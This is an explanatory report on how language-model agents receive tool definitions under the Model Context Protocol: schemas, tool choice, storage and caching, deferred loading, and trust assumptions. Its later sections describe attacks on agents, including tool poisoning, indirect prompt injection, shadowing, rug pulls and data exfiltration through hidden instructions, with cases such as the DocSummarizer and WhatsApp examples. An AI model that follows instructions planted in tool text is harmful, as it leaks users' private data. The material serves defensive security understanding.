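# Tool definitions in language model agents: how they are stored and what is assumed about the model's choice of tools

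## What is a tool definition, and how does a language model choose a tool?

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its knowledge comes from training text that ends at some date, so on its own it can describe the climate of New York but cannot give this afternoon's temperature there. It also has no access to a company's database or a user's calendar. Developers address these limits by giving the model *tools*, which are ordinary programs outside the model that fetch data or carry out actions such as sending an email. The model receives a *tool definition* for each tool, a short text containing the tool's name, a description of what it does, and an *input schema*. The input schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool takes.

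A language model uses a tool by writing a structured request. The application around the model, called the *host*, carries out the request and returns the result. A host can be a chat program or a code editor. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own". Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the model still only writes the request. A model that works through a task over several rounds of requests and results is an *agent*.

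OpenAI added this arrangement to its programming interface in June 2023 under the name "function calling". According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned two models to detect when a question needed a function and to reply with arguments in the right format. Each new data source still needed its own connecting code. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard to replace those separate connections, and announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).

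Adoption of MCP was quick. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) already listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that had announced support. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level, though this ratio does not show how many calls were made.

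### The parts of a definition

A weather tool is the standard teaching example in this field. The one below, shown without its display title and icon, comes from *Tools*, part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
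    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "description": "City name or zip code",
        "type": "string"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The name is the identifier the model must reproduce to request the tool. The *tool description* is free text in which the tool's author can write anything. The input schema follows JSON Schema, a common notation for describing the structure of data. In this example, it defines one argument, `location`, which is a required string. The schema also contains a free-text note about city names and zip codes, which the model reads too. MCP also allows a title and icons for display to people, an output schema that describes the structure of the result, and *tool annotations*, in which a server labels the behaviour of its own tool, for instance as read-only.

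Small differences in a tool definition's text change the arguments the model sends. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, the weather tool takes a city and state, with an optional temperature unit. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, it takes a city and country, and the unit is required. The same code could implement all three definitions, but a question about the weather in New York would probably still produce three different sets of arguments.

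Both companies therefore tell developers to word definitions carefully. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when not to use it. It gives a poor and a good definition of a stock-price tool. The poor one states only that the tool gets the price for a ticker, while the good one adds that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets. This is vendors' advice to customers, given without measurements, but it is consistent with how a model chooses a tool.

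### One weather question from start to finish

MCP divides the work between the host and any number of *MCP servers*. A server is a program that supplies tool definitions and executes the calls. It can run on the user's machine or on a company's remote machine. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host, connected to a local server for the files on the user's disk and a remote server belonging to Sentry, an error-monitoring service. For each server, the host has a small component called a client that maintains the connection.

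With the weather tool, the cycle runs as follows.

1. **Definition.** The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the definitions of its tools, `get_weather` among them, and the host places them where the model can read them.
2. **Question.** The user asks about the weather in New York. The host sends the model this question together with the definitions.
3. **Choice.** Instead of an answer, the model generates the name `get_weather`.
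4. **Arguments.** In the same output it generates a value for each argument, here the location "New York".
5. **Execution.** The host recognises the output as a request for a tool and sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments. The server runs its code.
6. **Result.** The server returns a line of text, 72°F and partly cloudy, with a flag to show that no error occurred. The host adds this to the conversation.
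7. **Answer.** The host runs the model a second time, on the longer text, and the model writes a reply that gives the user the temperature.

The model runs twice here, and the host has to supply the whole history the second time. In OpenAI's version of the example, the second request again contains the definition and the user's question, followed by the model's call and the tool's output. A larger task repeats the steps of calling a tool and returning its result until the model stops calling tools. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of preparing a user for a meeting, which may need one call to the calendar and others to recent Slack messages, related emails and documents on Google Drive.

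Servers do not need to retain anything between calls either. Since the July 2026 revision, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), every request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the host's identity, so any copy of a server can answer it. When one call depends on an earlier one, the model passes the necessary information along in its text. For example, a shop's server returns a basket number, and the model copies that number into the next call to add an item.

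A tool call can fail at several points. If the model generates the name of a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool exists but rejects its input, for example because a departure date is in the past, hosts should show the model the error message under the Model Context Protocol's recommendations, so that it can try again with a better value. Some model providers also offer a strict mode, which guarantees that the arguments fit the input schema but not that their values are correct. If the user meant New York, a call for the weather in York still passes every check because "York" is a valid string.

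### The choice as a function of text

The third step of the cycle, the choice, can be written compactly:

**t = M(q, d₁, …, dₙ)**

M is the model, and q is the query, which includes the user's question, the rest of the conversation and the developer's instructions. The terms d₁ to dₙ are the tool definitions currently visible to the model, and t is the tool name it generates, or no tool if it answers directly. A host with many tools may use *deferred loading*, an option described in Anthropic's *Tool reference* that withholds a definition from the model, and so from n, until a search identifies it as relevant.

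A language model chooses a tool by generating its name, as it would any other word in a reply, and no separate program makes the selection. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If a tool's name consists of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the probability that the model picks that tool is the product of the terms P(tₖ | q, d₁, …, dₙ, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) for k from 1 to m. Strictly speaking, M gives a probability for each possible choice, so the same question can lead to different tools on different runs. One example of a model picking the wrong tool therefore shows that the error can happen but gives little idea of how often.

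The formula does not include the tools' code. Anthropic tells developers that its model, Claude, "only receives the schema you provided and the result you returned". Before the first call, the model therefore cannot distinguish between two tools that have the same definition but different code. For example, one might only report the weather, while the other also keeps a copy of every location a user asks about. Once a tool has run, its result becomes part of q for the next choice, and the model may well react to an absurd temperature. But it still sees only the text the server returns, and a server can do many things that its reply doesn't show.

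The formula also implies that each definition can affect every choice, including a choice between two other tools, because M receives all the definitions at once. A simpler system might give each tool a separate score, s(q, dᵢ), and choose the tool with the highest. Suppose that the weather tool scores higher than the calendar tool for some question, and a developer then adds a currency converter. The simpler system might now choose the converter, but the order of the other two tools cannot change, because neither of their scores depends on the converter's definition. With a language model, a sentence in the converter's description can change the odds between the weather tool and the calendar, or the arguments that the model writes for either of them, even if the model never calls the converter. *Tool poisoning*, the planting of harmful instructions in a tool definition, can exploit this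 influence.

A long list of tools can make the model's choice less accurate. OpenAI recommends that developers make fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls the number "just a soft suggestion". Anthropic advises them to merge related operations into one tool because a shorter list leaves less room for ambiguity. Shared names are another problem, because the model identifies its chosen tool by name and two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. MCP requires no global register of names, so the specification leaves it to hosts to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix for each server. It advises hosts not to rely on the server's self-declared name to do this, since two servers may declare the same one.

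Some of a model's knowledge about particular tools comes from its training rather than from their definitions. For common operations such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic publishes fixed schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. The tools of an unfamiliar MCP server don't get this benefit.

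The host can also narrow the model's choice. Under OpenAI's settings, a developer can leave the decision to the model, require at least one call, name the function the model must call, restrict it to a subset of the tools, or forbid calls altogether. Forcing a call is becoming less common among the most advanced models. Several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error if a developer tries to force a tool call, so the developer can only leave the choice to the model or forbid calls. The host can ask the user for permission before running a tool, but by then the model has already chosen it.

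### Instructions, definitions and data in one text

The model receives the query and the definitions, which the formula lists separately, as a single sequence of text. The *context window* is the amount of text the model can read at one time, including instructions, tool definitions and conversation. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, which also holds the developer's standing instructions, in a syntax it has trained its models on. The definitions take up space in the context window, and developers pay for them as they do for any other input. Anthropic also assembles one prompt from several sources. The prompt begins with a line about the available tools and some formatting instructions, followed by the definitions and then the developer's own instructions. When a tool returns a result, the host adds it to the end of the text.

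In MCP, this joint text can bring together definitions from servers that are otherwise kept separate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The host keeps the full history and passes each server only what it needs. However, the host also collects the tools of all connected servers into what Model Context Protocol calls a unified registry for the model. A weather server cannot read what a banking server sends, but its definitions can end up a few lines away from the banking server's in the context window, where the model reads both. The protocol leaves the handling of that text to the host because it covers only the exchange of context and does not dictate how applications use their models.

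Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built database program sends a customer's name to the database separately from the command, so the name cannot act as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equally firm boundary. Providers mark which passages come from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to weigh them differently, but this is a learned tendency that can fail.

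*Indirect prompt injection* exploits such failures. The term refers to instructions that someone plants in material the model reads, as opposed to instructions from its user or developer. For example, a weather report might contain a sentence directing the model to do something else. The problem is as old as commercial function calling. When OpenAI announced function calling in June 2023, it cited a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output could "instruct the model to perform unintended actions". It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

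That warning concerned tool output, which reaches the model only after a call. The model also reads tool definitions, and under MCP their author is often a third party unknown to both the user and the host's developer. The model sees any instruction in a visible definition from the first question on, whatever that question is about, whereas it would see an instruction in a weather report only after someone asked about the weather.

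Researchers who test such attacks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of valid test runs in which the attacker achieved the aim:

**attack success rate = successful runs ÷ valid runs**

Each study chooses how to define the numerator and denominator of its attack success rate, so two published rates are comparable only if their definitions match. Suppose a team runs an attack 100 times, the model produces unusable output in 20 runs, and the attack works in 30. The rate is 37.5% if the team discards the unusable runs and 30% if it counts them as failures. The numerator varies even more. One team may record a success as soon as the model requests the wrong tool, while another waits until private data has left the machine. If the host blocks the call, only the first team would count the run as a success.

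## Where are tool definitions stored, and when does the model read them?

A harmful tool definition can stay in storage for months without affecting a model's choices. It can affect them only once the host, or the company that provides the model, copies it into the context window, which holds the text the model is currently working from. Storage is anything that outlasts a conversation, such as files, databases and the code on a server. Developers use the word "memory" for both storage and the context window, which makes it easy to misunderstand where a definition is. *Agent memory* in the broad sense includes both.

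A model can learn about a tool during training and store that knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can then use the tool without any description in the prompt.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long a definition lasts there | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code or configuration | The host's developer, sometimes the user | Until someone edits it | On each request that includes it |
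| MCP server | The server's operator | Until the operator changes it | Only after the host fetches it and adds it to the prompt |
| Client or gateway cache | The client or gateway, which copies the server's list | Usually for a time the server suggests | Only after the host adds the copy to the prompt |
| Searchable catalogue | The developer, or anyone the developer lets add tools | Until someone removes the entry | After a search finds it |
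| Context window | The host and the model's provider | For the conversation, or until the host shortens it | Whenever it generates text |
| Skill files and long-term memory | Users, developers and, in some products, the agent | Until someone edits or deletes the file | When the skill loads, or when a session starts |
| Model weights | Whoever trains the model | Until further training changes them | Never as text, since the effect comes from training |

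### From code and servers into the prompt

The simplest place to store a definition is the application's own code. Developers who use Google's Gemini models write a "function declaration" there, with the function's name, parameters and purpose, and send it with the user's prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI accept similar definitions with each request. An application that uses Anthropic's search feature for tools must send every definition with each request, and according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the company stores nothing from that search after the response. If a developer corrects a description, the model can therefore read the new version from the next request on.

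Users of a finished product often can't see these definitions. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2026 that the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models leave out the tool descriptions. He got a list by asking Claude to copy them out, though a model can make mistakes when it copies its own prompt.

With MCP, a server stores the tool definitions, and its operator can rewrite them at any time. After the host fetches them, they reach the model in the same way as definitions in the developer's code.

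The provider turns the list into text that the model has learned to read. OpenAI (2025) published the full format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It rewrites each JSON definition in a style borrowed from the programming language TypeScript. The weather tool from the MCP specification would come out roughly like this:

```typescript
// Get current weather information for a location
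type get_weather = (_: {
  // City name or zip code
  location: string,
}) => any;
```

The tool description is now a comment above the function, and the note about zip codes is a comment above the argument. A language model reads these comments like the rest of the text, although a computer running ordinary code would ignore them.

The format also affects the definitions' priority, because it puts them in the developer message with the developer's standing instructions. When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models should put the system message first, then the developer message, the user's messages, the model's own earlier messages and finally tool output. A host that copies third-party tool descriptions into the developer message therefore gives them priority over the user's messages, even if its developer didn't intend to. The same text in a tool's result would have the lowest priority.

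OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser tool and a Python tool, but the definitions of both tools still need to go into the prompt, in the system message.

Developers who use Claude can also add sample inputs to a tool definition, and the model reads them along with the schema. According to Anthropic, a simple sample adds about 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one 100 to 200. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that samples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

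The position of the definitions in the prompt affects cost. A provider can save the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, these results last five minutes, or one hour for a higher price. In Anthropic's prompts, the definitions come before the developer's instructions and the conversation, so changing any definition invalidates the saved results for the whole prompt. This gives developers a financial reason to leave definitions unchanged during a conversation. Changing the setting that forces or forbids tool calls invalidates only the results for the conversation messages, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*. The order of the tools also matters. In the July 2026 revision of MCP, servers return their tool lists in a fixed order, and Model Context Protocol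 gives cache stability as one reason.

### Loading a definition only when a search finds it

Tool definitions can fill a large part of the context window before the user has typed anything. Anthropic's example of a typical setup has five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools use 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 tools use 21,000, so the average Slack definition is more than twice as long as the average GitHub one. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems. But in its guide for agent developers, it estimates only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, so the number of tools alone is a poor predictor of token use.

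The other problem is accuracy. Anthropic tells developers that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once more than 30 to 50 are available. Deferred loading addresses both problems by keeping most definitions out of the context window until the model searches for them. With the weather tool, it works like this:

1. The application sends Anthropic all its definitions. It marks `get_weather` and most of the others with `defer_loading: true` and adds a search tool, which must stay visible.
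2. Anthropic builds the prompt with only the search tool and any definitions that the developer has not deferred.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York. Claude has no weather tool in view, so it calls the search tool with a pattern such as "weather".
4. Anthropic's servers compare the pattern with the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of the deferred tools. By default, the search returns references to at most five of them.
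5. Anthropic replaces each reference with the full definition, at that point in the conversation.
6. Claude reads the definition and calls `get_weather` in the usual way. The application runs the tool and returns the result.

According to Anthropic, the search usually loads three to five tools and cuts the space that tool definitions take up by more than 85%. In the five-server setup, the definitions would then take up about 8,000 tokens or fewer. In one of Anthropic's examples, the whole prompt shrinks from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 before any work begins.

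Search also improved accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, raising Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Both models date from 2025, and the newer one gained much less. Later models may gain less still, but the current documentation repeats the 30-to-50 threshold without specifying which models it applies to.

Deferred loading changes the formula for the model's choice. If D is the full catalogue, A the set of tools that are always visible, p the search pattern and R the search program, then:

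**t = M(q, A ∪ R(p, D))**

The model M still chooses the tool t based on the query q, but only from the tools in A and those the search returned. A definition outside both sets can't affect the choice between the others. But if the search pattern misses the right tool, the model can't choose it. A search without matches returns an empty list and no error, so the model may carry on without the tool.

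The wording of a definition therefore affects both whether the search program finds the tool and whether the model chooses it. Anthropic offers two built-in searches. One matches patterns of characters, and the other uses BM25, a long-established method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. For both, Anthropic recommends writing descriptions with the words users would use for the task. The same advice would work equally well for someone who wants their tool to appear in results more often than it should.

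Developers can also supply their own search, for example one based on *embeddings*. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a program can match "Will I need an umbrella?" to a weather tool although they share no important words. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) shows that such searches usually score a set of tools E for a request x by adding up separate scores:

**F(x, E) = Σ s(x, t), summed over the tools t in E**

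Some methods adjust each tool's embedding to reflect its relations to other tools, but they still score a set of tools by adding up the individual scores. A calendar tool therefore contributes the same amount whether or not an email tool is in the set. This works for a weather question but is less suited to a task such as preparing for a meeting, where the agent may need both tools and neither is much use alone.

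Deferring a tool hides less from the model in OpenAI's system than in Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, if a developer defers a function individually, the model still sees its name and description, but not its input schema. If the developer groups functions into a namespace or defers a whole MCP server, the model at first sees only the group's name and description. An instruction hidden in a tool description would therefore be visible from the start if the function were deferred individually in OpenAI's system, but in Anthropic's system or inside an OpenAI group, it would stay out of the prompt until a search loaded it.

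Either OpenAI or the application can run the tool search. An application that runs the search may return tools that were not in the original request, and OpenAI warns developers to check the schemas and "only expose trusted tool definitions". The catalogue can then be a database that changes while the agent is working, and anyone who can add an entry may be able to get text into the model's context.

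Once loaded, a definition usually stays for the rest of the conversation, but Anthropic and OpenAI store it differently. Anthropic keeps a reference in the conversation history, and its servers expand that reference on every request using the list of definitions the application sends. An edit to the list should therefore reach the model on the next request. When the application runs the search with OpenAI, the history contains the definition itself, so an old version can remain there after the developer corrects the original. The developer can remove it from the history, but this loses the saved processing from that point on.

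In long conversations, Anthropic's software kit for building agents replaces older messages with something shorter, which is called compaction. This also removes any tool definitions the agent found in those messages. According to Anthropic, the agent then has to search again the next time it needs one of those tools.

A search adds a round trip, so it isn't worthwhile for every application. Anthropic recommends it once there are about ten tools or 10,000 tokens of definitions, and suggests keeping the three to five most-used tools visible. Still, it has become a common default. Anthropic's agent kit turns it on when the model and platform support it, OpenAI's Agents API defers MCP tools automatically where it can, and GitHub describes the same arrangement for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent.

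Deferring a tool definition affects only what the model reads. In strict mode, for example, Anthropic builds the rules that make arguments match their schemas from the full list of tools, including those the model has not found.

### How long a host may reuse a server's list

Most MCP servers rarely change their list of tools, so a host that asked for the list before every request would usually get the same one back. Servers could already notify hosts of changes, but this required a connection that stayed open, which many hosts and servers had trouble supporting. *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the current rules, adds that a host can't learn from a notification how stable a list is. Until notifications arrive, the host can't distinguish a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second.

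Since July 2026, a server has had to include two extra fields when it returns its list of tools. The first, `ttlMs`, is the number of milliseconds for which the client, the part of the host that talks to the server, may treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* defines a list as fresh while:

**now < time received + ttlMs**

Suppose a weather server returns its tool list at 12:00 with `ttlMs` set to 300000, or five minutes, so the list is fresh until 12:05. At 12:02 the host needs the list for a new question and uses its stored copy. At 12:03 the server's operator rewrites the description of `get_weather`, but the server sends no notification. A question at 12:04 still reaches the model with the old description. The copy becomes stale at 12:05, but the client should wait to fetch a new one until it next needs the list. When the next question comes at 12:09, the client fetches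 the new description, and a new five-minute period begins.

If the server had sent a change notification at 12:03, the stored copy would have become stale as soon as the client received it. Under the July revision, a client gets such notifications only if it has opened a stream for them. The client may also fetch the list early if it suspects a change, for instance after an unexpected error about a missing tool. If the server is down when the five minutes end, the client may keep using the old list.

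The number is therefore a hint about freshness. The server may still change its tools within the five minutes, and the client need not keep a copy. A value of 0 means the list is already stale when it arrives, and clients treat a negative or missing value as 0. A long list can come in several pages that expire separately, so a host that refreshes only one page may end up with duplicate or missing tools. The Model Context Protocol recommends fetching all the pages again when a host needs a consistent list.

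McCaffrey called the risk of a server setting a very long lifetime minimal because clients can ignore the hint, but the risk depends on the client. The official Python kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, caches by default and follows the server's hints, though it caps lifetimes at 24 hours. A day is still a long time for a faulty description to stay in use after its author has fixed it, but the cache would also delay a harmful change.

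The second field, `cacheScope`, determines whether users can share a stored list. Suppose two employees, Alice and Bob, reach the weather server through the same company gateway, a program that passes requests between many users and many servers. Alice's request arrives first, and the gateway stores the list it receives. If the server marked the list "public", the gateway may give Bob the same copy two minutes later without contacting the server. If the server marked it "private", the gateway may reuse the copy only for requests with Alice's authorization. Bob has a different access token, so the gateway must fetch a list for him.

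"Public" suits a weather server that offers everyone the same tools, but it would be a mistake for a server that shows extra tools to administrators. If Alice is an administrator, Bob could receive her list, and his model would then read definitions of tools he isn't supposed to know about. Alice could also receive Bob's list, which would leave her model without tools she needs. This can happen even if the server asked Alice to log in, because the "public" label permits sharing beyond her authorization. The Python guide describes the scope as "a label, not a lock", so the server still has to check permissions when someone calls a tool.

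The official kits have cautious defaults. The Python kit sends a lifetime of 0 and the scope "private" unless the server's author chooses otherwise, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* guide for the PHP kit gives the same defaults. The Python client keeps even "public" lists separate for each user unless the developer turns sharing on. When sharing is on, a server that wrongly labels one customer's data "public", by accident or on purpose, can expose it to all the others.

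Under these rules, the client can detect when its copy of the list is out of date, but the host decides when to put a new version in the model's context window. The provider also keeps a separate prompt cache, which holds the processed prompt and has its own lifetime.

### Skill files and long-term memory

The model can also read about tools in files that are not formally tool definitions. A *skill* is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a particular kind of task comes up. A skill for monthly reports might specify which database tool to query first and which date format to use. A skill doesn't need an input schema, so the host can't check a call against it, but the model reads it together with the definitions and may follow it when choosing a tool.

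According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code adds a skill's instructions to the conversation as messages when the skill loads. A skill loaded late in a session can therefore change how the model uses tools it has had from the beginning.

Long-term memory is usually loaded earlier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads a project file called `CLAUDE.md`, along with its automatic memory, when a session starts and again after the user clears or compacts the conversation. For other applications, Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude save and retrieve information across conversations. The application carries out the file operations, so its developer decides where to store the files and how long to keep them.

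A note in such a file can work like an extra line in a tool description. If an agent records that the currency converter gives better results than the banking tool, it may read that note in a later session and prefer the converter, even though neither definition has changed. The note may have been accurate when the agent wrote it. But an agent can also write down something it read on a web page or in a tool's result, and that text then stays in the file after the conversation ends.

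### Tools stored in model weights

Researchers have also tried to do without written definitions. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, gave each tool its own token, which they called a "toolken", and left the language model itself unchanged. A language model computes a list of numbers h from the text so far and compares it with a stored list of numbers for each word token. Hao and colleagues added one such list for each tool:

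**P(next token) = softmax([W_words ; W_tools] · h)**

W_words contains the numbers for ordinary tokens and W_tools contains those for the tools. Softmax turns the scores computed from both into probabilities, so the model can pick a calculator at the same step where it would otherwise pick the next word. Training adjusts only W_tools, using examples of each tool in use. After choosing a tool, the model still needs a few written examples in the prompt to produce the arguments.

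The benefit appeared mainly with more tools. With four arithmetic operations as tools, the method solved 33% of problems, against 32% for ReAct, which describes the tools in the prompt. With 13 operations, it solved 73% of one-step questions, against 57% for ReAct. It solved only 15% of questions that needed several steps, against 6% for ReAct, and the test included just 60 such questions.

ToolGen, a later system, also gives each tool a token, but it trains the model itself on a catalogue of about 47,000 tools. The model learns to connect each tool's documentation with its token, and a user's request with the right tool. As *LoSemB* (2025) points out, every new tool needs another token and more training. A developer who uses written definitions can instead add a tool by adding a few lines to the next request.

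*ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models trained this way know their tools. On the benchmark's usual single-tool-collection queries, which are long and detailed, the right tool was among the model's top 50 suggestions more than 90% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to generate shorter requests, closer to what people type, and tested the trained models on 500 that passed automatic checks. The best trained model found a suitable tool for 44.4% of them, compared with 55.6% for an ordinary embedding search. Some of the models also did little better than chance on factual questions about tools they could retrieve. They had apparently learned which phrasings go with which token but little about what the tools do. Most of these tests used models with only four billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

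Current products mostly rely on written definitions, with a search when the list is long.

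## What does a system take on trust when the model chooses, and who checks it?

When a model chooses a tool based on text that a stranger may have written, the system around it relies on six assumptions, usually unstated. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### Six assumptions behind a tool choice

The model treats a tool's description as true because it has nothing to compare it with before the first call. Even a model that refuses every suspicious instruction would call a weather tool that secretly stores users' locations, because the description mentions only the weather. Other descriptions contain instructions that the user never notices. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud, describes an open-source server called DocSummarizer that summarises documents but has a hidden instruction in its metadata to collect email addresses and send them to an outside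 site. The model follows this instruction when users upload contracts or employee lists.

The model reads all the tool definitions together, so one tool's definition can change how the model uses another tool. A person who reviews tools one at a time can miss this because they assume that each definition affects only its own tool. For example, adding a currency converter might change how the model uses a banking tool, and rechecking the banking server would reveal no problem. This is called *shadowing*. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes a case in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages.

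Approval also assumes that a definition hasn't changed since the user approved it. According to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking them again, often without their knowledge. The model then reads a text that the user never approved. If the new text is harmful, the change is called a *rug pull*. The malicious server in the WhatsApp case offered a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use.

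Users can object only to text they can see. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text the model reads comes from somewhere other than the user. They intercepted the first request to the main model from 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each run in a fresh sandbox with the same five-word prompt. In the latest releases of three agents, the agent's own tool definitions made up most of the request, before the user had added any MCP server. In one release of Claude Code, the prompt was 0.03% of the request. A real task would take up a larger share, but the agents' interfaces generally don't show the rest. If a host shows only a display title such as "Weather Information Provider", the user can't object to a sentence further down in the definition.

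MCP leaves each host to decide which servers to trust, and most hosts treat the installation of a server as proof of trust, according to Model Context Protocol's blog post on tool annotations. These hosts therefore treat a company's internal server the same as a stranger's server from the internet. According to the NSA, some systems also look up tool names automatically in public registries or local code, so an attacker who registers a similar name can get their own program loaded in place of the intended one.

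The last assumption, that a short list of tools limits the harm, is unreliable because the possible damage depends on what the tools can do together. A short list does help the model choose accurately. Willison's term "lethal trifecta" refers to three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event and only two tools, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Whether a tool that searches emails is safe therefore depends on which other tools are available. Sometimes a single server has all three capabilities. The NSA points to GitHub's MCP server, where users gave the tools blanket access to act for them. A compromised tool could read a private code repository and publish its contents in a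 public one.

### What the July 2026 specification requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat the tool annotations in a definition as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it doesn't define "trusted". It states this rule with MUST, its word for requirements, rather than SHOULD, which marks recommendations that an implementer may set aside with good reason.

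The specification recommends human control of tool calls (a "SHOULD") but does not require it. It says that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask for confirmation. Clients should also log tool use and show users the arguments before sending them to the server, to prevent data leaks. Because these are recommendations, a host that runs every call without asking can still conform to the specification. Such hosts have legitimate uses, such as running an agent that processes invoices overnight, when nobody is there to approve calls.

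Servers have stricter duties than clients. They must validate the inputs to their tools, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. These rules mainly help when the server's operator is honest but its callers or data can't be trusted. The operator of a malicious server can ignore them, and the host cannot check whether the server's code follows them.

The specification also requires clients that connect over the web to reject some tool definitions, but for a technical reason. A definition can mark an argument for copying into the headers of a web request, where network equipment can read it. If that mark is malformed, the client must leave the tool out of the list. No equivalent rule covers a description that is false or that gives instructions about another server's tools.

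Anthropic used stronger wording about consent in its earlier overview for the November 2025 revision, which listed as a key principle that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The NSA quotes a statement from the same documentation that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The protocol defines messages between programs, and these can't prove that a person read and understood a dialog box.

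### Labels that servers give their own tools

MCP added tool annotations in March 2025. They consist of an optional display title and four yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if missing | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
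| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults describe the worst case. If `get_weather` has no annotations, a host that follows the defaults treats it as a tool that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and can reach the outside world. An honest author would mark it as read-only, and the host could then stop asking for permission before each forecast. According to Model Context Protocol, many servers have no annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

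The meaning of `openWorldHint` also depends on where the server runs. "Outside" could mean anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond the company's network. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, hosts should treat whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

The maintainers disagreed about annotations from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A server that deletes files can be labelled read-only, and a host that relies on the label will skip the confirmation that might have stopped the deletion. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title.

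The maintainers compromised by keeping the annotations, calling all of them hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The main argument for this is that some servers deserve trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can rely on their annotations to decide which calls need approval, and the host can combine annotations with other information in the rules it enforces. Accurate annotations also help users understand a tool before they run it. Model Context Protocol argues that a title is useful even from an untrusted server because the worst result is a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk if the title is all the user sees when approving a call, since a misleading title could lead them to approve it.

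The objection is much stronger for labels that make a tool look safer than it is, because the defaults are cautious and other false labels do little harm. If a server falsely marks its tool as destructive, the user only sees an unnecessary warning. A host could therefore accept warnings from any server but reassurances only from servers it trusts. Most of the benefit would still come from trusted servers, because reassuring labels are the ones that save users time.

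At the time of the post, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as friction and preferred to run tools in a sandbox, while large companies wanted more annotations than MCP had.

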